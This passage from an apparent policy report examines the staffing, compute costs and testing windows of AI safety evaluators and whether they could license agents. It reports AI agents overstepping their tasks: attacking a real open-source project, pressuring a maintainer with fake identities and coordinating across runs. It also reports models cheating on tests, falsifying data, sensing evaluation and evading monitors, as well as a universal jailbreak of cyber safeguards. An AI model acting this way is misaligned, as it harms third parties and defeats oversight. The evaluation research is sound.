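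Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken policies on sensitive information and that the firings weren't about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

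### Leaders who left

The American centre's trouble keeping a director has little to do with pay. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Legal protection against removal might have kept Burns in the post, but a higher salary would not have. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no explanation for the departure. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is also its acting director, according to ABC News.

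AISI has also changed leaders quickly, though for more ordinary reasons. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, left for a more senior government job in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Adam Beaumont was interim director until August 2026, when he returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His replacement is Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

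In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* listed Beaumont, Jade Leung and Irving in their posts, but all three had left them by late November. Leung stepped down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving, the chief scientist, decided to return to California for family reasons and start a nonprofit.

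The leadership structure of the AI Security Institute (AISI) should limit the disruption from Beaumont's departure. *Director AISI*, the advertisement for his successor, describes the director and the chief research officer as equal leaders. The director is in charge of policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer is in charge of the science. If either leaves, the other is still there to lead. But if AISI ever issued permits, somebody would have to decide whose judgement prevailed when the two disagreed.

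It is less clear how many ordinary technical staff leave, or why. ABC News gives no number for the departures from the American centre. AISI listed no technical vacancies on its careers page in late November, a month after the Treasury promised it another £120 million, but it may have been between hiring rounds.

### Moving between evaluators and developers

Many of these people have worked for both evaluators and developers. Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined AISI, and the red team that advertised in September includes people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. People also move from evaluators to developers. Korbak worked at AISI before he joined OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni, another of the three researchers OpenAI fired, came from Apollo Research.

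People who move between developers and evaluators spread knowledge. Former developer staff know practical ways to get more out of a model and can tell when a company's answer leaves something out. Evaluators who join developers can take an outsider's concerns with them. After their dismissal, Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

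But with $1.9 million at stake, an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a strong reason not to annoy it. An official who has come from a developer may still own its shares. Former developer staff may also share developers' blind spots. Irving writes that he arrived at AISI with "AI lab blinders on", and that groupthink is one reason companies' safety work stays within a narrow range. An evaluator full of former developer staff might check carefully for the problems that developers already worry about and overlook others.

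A conflict of interest can quickly become indefensible. Matt Clifford joined Anthropic while he was chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, and then resigned from ARIA in September 2026. The safeguards meant to manage the conflict lasted five days, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), and members of parliament asked how the arrangement had been approved. ARIA doesn't test or license models, but a similar case at a body that does could cast doubt on its past decisions.

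The usual remedies are a ban on owning shares in the companies concerned, a waiting period before joining one of them, and a rule that people stay out of cases involving a former employer. All of these have drawbacks for a small team. Under the even split calculated earlier, AISI would have about five people for each combination of research area and developer. If two of them had worked for that developer, they would have to stay out of the case, leaving three to handle it. A waiting period would make the job less attractive to people who have already accepted much lower pay.

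The present openness is probably worth the risk for a body that only advises the government, because the government can weigh its advice against other sources. A body that could refuse a permit would need the share ban and the waiting period, and should expect to pay its staff more to make up for those restrictions.

### Weaknesses that developers missed

Small outside teams have repeatedly found problems that much richer companies missed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

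Transformer says CAISI's staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so that zero doesn't show that they were weak. In 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI may be absent from the 2026 cards because its staff is smaller, or it may have reported its findings privately.

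The flaws AISI has found are good evidence that its staff can compete with the developers' own testers at breaking safeguards. They are much weaker evidence that AISI could decide whether to grant a permit, because finding one way past a safeguard doesn't show how many others remain, which a licensing body would have to judge.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same method could help estimate how many weaknesses in a model remain undiscovered. Suppose a developer finds 40 weaknesses and AISI, searching separately, finds 10, of which the developer already knew 5. The developer had found half of AISI's 10, which suggests that its own 40 are about half of the total, or 80. The two teams have found 45 between them, so about 35 remain. If the developer had already known 9 of AISI's 10, the estimated total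 would be about 44, with about three left to find.

AISI finds 10 weaknesses in both cases, but the model is in a much worse state in the first. A licensing body would therefore need to know the overlap between the two lists as well as the number of weaknesses found. Even then, the estimate of total weaknesses would probably be too low, because easy weaknesses tend to appear on both lists and make the search look more complete than it is.

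Breaking safeguards is also the part of the job that depends least on a developer's private knowledge. Irving says that where developers agree on the threat and have defences in place, as with jailbreaks for biological misuse, AISI can concentrate on breaking those defences. Experts still disagree about how plausible loss of control to AI systems is and what form it would take. Decisions about long autonomous runs are more like the loss-of-control case. A skilled outside team can show that a company's monitor misses a particular attack, but it would need the company's logs to estimate how often the monitor would miss harmful behaviour over thousands of hours of ordinary work.

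## What a thorough test costs in compute and secure facilities

Running agents for thousands of hours also costs money. Evaluators spend most of it on tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The number of tokens they can afford largely determines what they can learn from a test.

### Why cheap tests understate ability

With a small token budget, an agent looking for a file on a practice network can scan the machines and try the most obvious way in. With ten times as many tokens, it can notice that this way is a dead end, go back, write its own tool and try something else. Extra attempts also help. A model that solves a task one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

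The best evidence on the size of this effect is AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*. AISI's March study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also provided evidence of it.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which an agent has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models also tried The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens. The agents learned whether they had succeeded and could keep trying if they hadn't.

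Agents solved about 8% of the capture-the-flag tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI's earlier work stopped agents at 2.5 million tokens, so all of those successes would have been counted as failures. AISI also estimated time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For frontier models, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

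Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget also understates how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's earlier estimate, made at the small budget, was that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If the same correction applies, the doubling time is about three months. An evaluator who kept the same token budget from year to year would underestimate each new release by more than the last.

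Extra tokens help only on some tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it wrote. Companies are also most likely to leave agents unsupervised for days on these tasks.

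Fifty million tokens cost around $100 at the price assumed below, so any criminal group could afford to spend that many on a small hacking task. High-budget scores call for more caution when the test tells the agent whether it has succeeded, because they may overstate how well it would do when it has to judge its own work. An intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but an agent rewriting a payment system may get no such signal. McFadyen and colleagues found that telling the agent whether an answer was right made a material difference on some of their other tests.

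### The bill for one test

The main running costs of a test of ability are:

cost = (tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token) + human baselines + staff time for reading transcripts

The table calculates this for two invented suites of 100 tasks each. Tasks in one suite take a skilled person an hour, and tasks in the other take 24 hours of work, or three working days. The price per token is the least certain input. In November 2025, Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.5 were $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. But a long-running agent mostly rereads its own history, for which Anthropic charged only a tenth of the reading price. If 90% of the tokens are reread and 3% are written, the average price is about $1.55 per million, which the table rounds up to $2. The strongest models of late 2026 may cost several times as much.

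| | Hour-long tasks | Day-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks × attempts | 100 × 5 | 100 × 5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 3 million | 100 million |
| Tokens, at $2 per million | $3,000 | $100,000 |
| Human baselines, three people per task at $100 an hour | $30,000 | $720,000 |
| Reading one transcript in five, at $175 an hour | $8,750 (half an hour each) | $70,000 (four hours each) |
| Total for the first model | $41,750 | $890,000 |
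| Each further model | $11,750 | $170,000 |

The hourly rate for reading transcripts is IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, divided by 2,000 hours. Someone has to read the transcripts of failures as well as successes because a bug in the test can make a good model look weak, as AISI points out in an account of its transcript analysis.

People cost more than tokens in both columns, even though much of the discussion is about compute. But the human baselines are a one-off cost. An evaluator who tested ten models a year on the day-long suite would spend about $2.4 million in the first year, nearly a quarter of the American centre's $10 million. If tokens cost $10 per million, the bill would be $6.4 million, mostly for tokens.

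The same arithmetic gives a rough cost for AISI's finding about time horizons. Running 71 tasks five times each costs at most $1,775 with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and at most $35,500 with a cap of 50 million. The higher cap raises the estimated horizon from two hours to 14 for about $34,000 more per model, which is good value for an evaluator.

The formula leaves out the cost of building the tasks. If each day-long task takes one employee two weeks to write and debug, 100 tasks cost about $1.4 million. Models can't yet do this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

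The table also doesn't cover tests for rare harmful behaviour, whose cost depends mainly on how rare a harm the evaluator wants to rule out. As calculated earlier, ruling out a rate of more than one harmful act in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without a harmful act. Running an agent that used 10 million tokens an hour for that long would cost $60,000. If a reviewer could check six agent-hours in an hour, the review would add $87,500, for a total of about $150,000.

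That is affordable, but a standard of one harmful act in 1,000 hours is loose, because it allows an agent that runs all year almost nine. Tightening it to one in 100,000 hours multiplies the cost by 100, to about $15 million. That is more than the American centre's whole annual appropriation, while AISI could pay for six such tests if it did nothing else. Each test would cover one agent in one setting, and a new version of the model could make the result obsolete.

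### Longer tasks, higher bills

METR's time horizons normally use a 50% success rate rather than AISI's 80%. To measure one, METR needs some tasks that the model usually finishes and some that it usually doesn't. If the model finishes nearly all of them, METR learns only that the horizon is long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff adjust the tools and prompts on a small practice set, then run every task in the main set six times, about 1,000 runs in all. They often have to restart runs because the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty.

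As models improve, evaluators keep needing longer and harder tasks to test them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. By May it warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of harder tasks and estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

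A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise in a year. If that continues, evaluators will need to replace the day-long suite within a year with tasks that take a skilled person 240 hours, or six working weeks. Baselines for 100 such tasks, with three people on each, would cost $7.2 million at $100 an hour. The evaluator would also have to find 300 skilled professionals willing to spend six weeks on a test. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

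Longer tasks also raise token bills. AISI compared how long humans take on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. The fitted exponent was between 0.7 and 1.0. If it describes how token needs grow with task length, tasks ten times as long need five to ten times the tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, at thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. It implies roughly a thousand times the tokens for a task 60 times as long, which is hard to reconcile with the fitted exponent, so a careful budget would allow for the steeper estimate. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At $2 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt costs $2,000, and 500 of them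 cost $1 million.

Token prices may fall fast enough to offset much of this cost, but skilled engineers' wages won't. Small evaluators could therefore give up human baselines, which rely on those engineers, before any other part of a thorough test.

### Where evaluators get their compute

Most tests of American frontier models run on the developer's own chips or those of its cloud partners. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) tested it under an unpaid agreement through an API, which let METR's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. METR has also accepted free access and computing credits from developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised similar credits to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. These credits pay only for the tokens used in testing.

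Evaluators also rent ordinary cloud machines to run the practice networks and the agents' tools, and to store transcripts. These machines cost much less than the tokens, since a simulated office network doesn't need AI chips.

Britain gives AISI priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which few other evaluators have. The main machine so far is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. However, this computing is little help in testing the models that matter most.

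A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that a computer multiplies with the incoming text to produce each new token. Running the model requires these weights, which developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep on their own systems. AISI's software in Bristol can therefore send a question to Claude, but Anthropic's servers have to compute the answer. The supercomputer could host the simulated network that Claude attacks, although that job doesn't require such a powerful machine.

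Handing over the weights would create a second place to steal them from. Engineers would also have to get a model built for one company's systems to run properly on different machines. A developer could reasonably refuse until the Bristol site was as secure as its own data centres, and a government that received the weights would have to defend them against foreign intelligence services.

The supercomputer is useful for testing models whose weights are public. An institute can run these models on any suitable machine for as long as it likes. It can also modify them, for example by training away a refusal to see how the model responds without it. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put both open systems and those behind access controls within the institute's scope from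 the beginning, but public machines are far more useful for testing the open systems. Public machines also suit AISI's own research, such as training a small model to monitor other agents.

Even for that work, the computing capacity is modest compared with a developer's. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had reached about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, so OpenAI's capacity was equivalent to nearly 400 Isambard-AIs, and the company has kept building since.

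But an evaluator needs only a small fraction of that. In October 2025 OpenAI said that outside software developers were putting 6 billion tokens a minute through its API. At that rate, the 50 billion tokens in the day-long suite amount to about eight minutes of traffic. This comparison may somewhat understate the load, because an unreleased model may be larger and slower than the average model behind the API. Still, a frontier developer could supply all the tokens for a thorough outside test using very little of its capacity. But the evaluator has to ask for them, and the developer may limit how fast it can use them. Finishing the day-long suite in a week takes about 83,000 tokens a second without a break, so an evaluator promised enough tokens still couldn't finish in time if its connection allowed only a tenth of that rate.

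### Ways to economise

An evaluator can save a good deal of compute by stopping a test early. If a model has solved an easy task all eight times it was run, two more runs add almost no information. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that updates the range of plausible values for a model's score as results come in and ends the runs when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned length.

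The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, used an evaluation of 200 items with ten repetitions each. Across nine settings, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. The trials used cheap, plentiful public benchmarks, such as school and university science questions. The savings would be smaller on a test of autonomy, because a suite with five attempts at each of a few long tasks has much less repetition to cut. AISI concedes this but adds that cutting even a few very expensive runs is worthwhile.

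Early stopping is riskiest when the event is rare. An agent that attacks a stranger's computer in one run out of 200 will usually look well behaved after 50. The tool helps by requiring more data when the estimated success rate drops below 1%, but no stopping rule can reduce the 3,000 clean hours in the earlier calculation. A stopping rule could save money only on bad agents, by ending the test once they had done enough harm to fail it.

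How much precision an evaluator needs depends on the decision. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that a fixed-size test wastes compute for some purposes and is unreliable for others. A licensing body that only needs to know whether an agent is above or below a threshold could stop testing early in clear cases and save its money for close ones. Companies would probably complain that it had tested some of them more than others, so it would need to publish its rule for when to stop in advance.

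Evaluators could also predict a model's results at large token budgets by running it at several small ones and extending the curve. AISI is working on this, and on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more tokens stop bringing harder tasks within reach. But the curve changes shape from one generation of models to the next. A forecast fitted to last year's models would probably underestimate this year's, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

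Evaluators can also save by splitting one long attempt into several short ones run in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues found that this worked best on questions a model can answer from knowledge and reasoning alone, and worst on tasks where the model has to keep changing the same environment. Splitting up a three-day task on a live system would defeat most of the test's purpose.

Human baselines are the largest item in the table, so they are the most tempting to cut. METR already relies on expert estimates instead for some tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a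 factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to METR's latest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Cheap baselines are therefore good enough for a researcher measuring how fast AI is improving, but a regulator that set a limit at, say, 40 hours would have trouble defending it in court with the same data.

To save staff time, METR has language models and keyword searches flag suspicious transcripts, which several people then check. This is sensible with 1,000 runs, but people may never see a kind of misbehaviour that the search wasn't designed to catch. An evaluator can also save time by skipping some models altogether. METR says that it has limited capacity and can't promise complete coverage, and its spring 2026 list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Unlike a nonprofit, a body that issues permits couldn't leave such gaps, because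 it would have to deal with every applicant.

### A safe place to run the tests

To prevent harm when testing an agent that can attack computers, evaluators put it in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment from which it shouldn't be able to reach anything else. They also control its internet connection and record what it does. The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests began with a gap in these safeguards.

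AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two practice networks, in which seven models made 122 runs. The agents had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full capabilities. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes and found that it had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several online identities and used them to press a human maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. All the runs had ended within an hour of the alert.

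A wider search found 19 actions outside the agents' task, in 10 of the 122 runs. One run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so it must have acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on an alert human.

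That rate of one in five is less reliable than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The usual statistics, including the calculation of clean hours above, assume independent runs. Isolating runs therefore matters for the quality of the evidence as well as for safety.

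The agents used access that AISI had deliberately left open, and none broke out of the sandbox. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. Faulty instructions in some tasks also led agents to treat going outside the exercise as the only way to succeed. Some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened.

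The lack of live monitoring was the most expensive weakness to fix. The misbehaviour began on Saturday 25 July, and AISI's general security systems caught it after the fact, on Tuesday morning, because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. Software can do most of the monitoring, but someone has to be on duty to respond. Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, which costs $1.75 million a year at IFP's rate. That is 2% of AISI's budget and more than a sixth of the American centre's.

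Before restarting its riskiest tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tightened its procedures with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Monitors follow runs live and can flag or block actions outside the task. Test designers have to assume that an agent may exceed its instructions, so they limit in advance what it could reach and check that it can solve the task by the intended route. When AISI announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, it described this as only the first phase of the work.

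Tighter controls make a test less realistic. An agent without access to the open internet is a weaker attacker than a criminal who has it, so its score understates the danger. The agent may also realise that its surroundings are artificial, and might then behave better than it would elsewhere. In April, AISI found that an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes could name the institute, infer who was operating it and piece together a timeline of recent research. Simulations are still informative. In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in simulated settings, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

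Developers with far more money have had similar failures. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had come to light earlier the same month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. A bigger budget would have bought AISI live monitoring sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily have made anyone question an old assumption about internet access. Governments have begun to set out what they expect. For example, Australia's cyber security agency now has guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

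AISI could not run its riskiest tests for about nine weeks. As an adviser, it could tell ministers that some results would be late. A body that issued permits would need a rule for handling applications while its laboratory was shut. Approving agents untested would defeat the purpose of the permits, and refusing them all would penalize companies for the regulator's mistake.

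## How much time evaluators get

Outside evaluators often have only about a week with a new model before release. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of large-scale risks. AEF-1, a standard for third-party testing, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

### Testing windows since 2023

Developers often don't publish how much time outside testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the figures available up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The rows on Claude Opus 4.6 below come from that list. The others come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests models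 for biological risks.

| Model and 2026 release | Evaluator | Time with the model | Version tested | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | Any formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints, slightly different from the released model | A systematic test of the safeguards against attack |
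| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Not stated | Representative launch checkpoint, and one that refused less | Verifying the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June (preview) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, and one with refusals removed | A robust time horizon |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final version | Substantial evidence about alignment |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | "Limited" | Not stated | Tests of how well monitors catch the model when it works as an agent |

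None of the stated windows reaches 20 business days. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it needed new experiments and expected them to take a long time to develop. It had received a first checkpoint 12 days before release.

Evaluators used to get more time with models before release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and red-teamers had roughly two and a half months with versions of GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. That September, METR had six days with o1-preview. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Later that year, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, but AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight days with Claude Opus 4.5.

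### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. These safeguards mattered because the model had completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

According to OpenAI's system card, experts at AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

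OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns that outside red-teamers had run against the cyber safeguards. It reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak they found. The company can also ban accounts that show signs of misuse, and it reserves some sensitive capabilities for vetted security workers.

OpenAI's statement is reassuring about known attacks, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one. Finding one took six hours on the version AISI broke. The statement covers only jailbreaks from OpenAI's own campaigns, so it also doesn't show whether AISI's attack still worked at launch.

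Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it accepted that the new safeguards might be robust. This conclusion is slightly too harsh because outsiders did attack the final configuration, although OpenAI, not the outsiders, reported the results.

AISI would have needed a day or two to repeat six hours of expert work. It mainly needed a working version of the safeguards and a release date that could be postponed until it had tested them.

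### What takes the time

Evaluators can save time on the runs themselves by doing many at once. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, but one of its experiments still included 30,000 runs of a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 control runs, whose prompts explained the harm that false data would do.

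Despite the large samples, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence about Astra's alignment. It cited the short testing window and Astra's awareness of being tested, which the model expressed in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Repeating the same experiment another 30,000 times would have reduced the statistical error but not resolved Apollo's doubt.

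Developers can speed up automated attacks in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. That search would take one GPU about 80 years, but 10,000 GPUs could finish it in less than three days.

A single long run is harder to shorten. When OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, the model took 29 hours. Experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the real one's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. The two runs took 41 hours in total, more than half the length of Apollo's three-day window. If an agent may work unsupervised for three days, observing one complete run takes three days, and someone still has to read the transcript afterward.

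Faulty tests also take up time, even at companies with plenty of staff. OpenAI corrected Astra's published HealthBench scores 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. In a biology test, some checkpoints inferred how many correct answers to expect from a setting visible to the model that had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI found this by analysing transcripts.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on reading the transcripts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. More runs would have helped little until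 someone decided which successes were legitimate.

AI models can do some of the reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. But AI reviewers make mistakes. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a suite of 297 scenarios in which AI graders flagged some apparent sabotage. People reviewed those cases and found that the graders were wrong, so without that review AISI might have reported sabotage that never happened.

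Evaluators need to collect human baselines before the testing window opens, because finding hundreds of skilled people takes longer than most windows last. If a team discovers on the second day that its tasks are too easy, it can write harder ones, but it won't know how people perform on them.

Evaluators may also need to run follow-up experiments to understand a surprising result. In simulated hacking tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and when the model was released, AISI didn't yet know how far this explained the attacks. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is much less worrying than one that would attack real ones. AISI published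 its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

### Five, fifteen and thirty days

Suppose five people run the day-long suite costed earlier, with its 500 attempts and four hours of reading per transcript. The tasks and human baselines are ready, and the connection is fast enough to finish every attempt in a week of running day and night. The team might divide its working days like this:

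| Work | 5-day window | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting and checking the set-up | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Trial runs, better prompts, repairs to tasks | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Main runs | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reading transcripts | ½ | 3 | 10 |
| Retesting after the developer's fixes | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Writing the report | ½ | 1 | 3 |
| **Attempts finished** | about 140 | 500 | 500 |
| **Transcripts read** | 5 | 30 | 100 |

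The five-day team can report a score but has hardly checked what it means. If the agent does something seriously wrong in one attempt out of 50, five randomly chosen transcripts have about a 10% chance of including such an attempt. With 30 transcripts the chance is just under half, and with 100 it is about 90%. Automated searches would improve these odds.

If the 15-day window were extended to the EU code's 20 days and the extra time were spent reading, evaluators would read 80 transcripts instead of 30. Hiring five more readers would double the number read in any of the windows. A larger team could also start reading before the main runs finished.

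Extra staff would help much less with retesting, because the evaluator has to wait for the developer to understand the weakness, change the safeguards and deliver a working version. The five-day schedule leaves no time for this, so a team that found a serious flaw on the fourth day would have to report it without knowing whether the developer had fixed it.

### The model tested and the model released

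An evaluator who starts early has more time but may test a version of the model that the public never uses. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model.

Slight differences are often harmless, but a model can gain important abilities late in training. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's ability to control its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, rose markedly during training. On reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about what to write in it 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with only an early checkpoint could have been too confident that monitors would work.

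Products can also change after release without changing their names. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 but kept the July version in its coding agent, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. From that day, it would have been unclear which version a permit for "GPT-5.6 Sol" covered.

The same model can have different safeguards depending on how customers access it. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour can pause an Astra agent mid-conversation, but not when a customer uses certain kinds of API request, and one older interface doesn't have the monitor. If a regulator approved three-day runs because of that monitor, the approval would make sense only for customers whose agents the monitor could pause.

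A permit would therefore have to specify the model's weights, its safeguards and the interface. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, could identify the exact weights. Filters and monitors are harder to specify because companies adjust them constantly, sometimes to fix weaknesses that evaluators have just found. Requiring a full test after each adjustment would discourage companies from fixing weaknesses, so the regulator would need a quick check for small changes.

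### Four models in seven weeks

Rapid releases make all of this harder. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind's release on 18 November was its fourth in seven weeks. OpenAI introduced six models in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families between 26 June and 22 September, in addition to the August updates.

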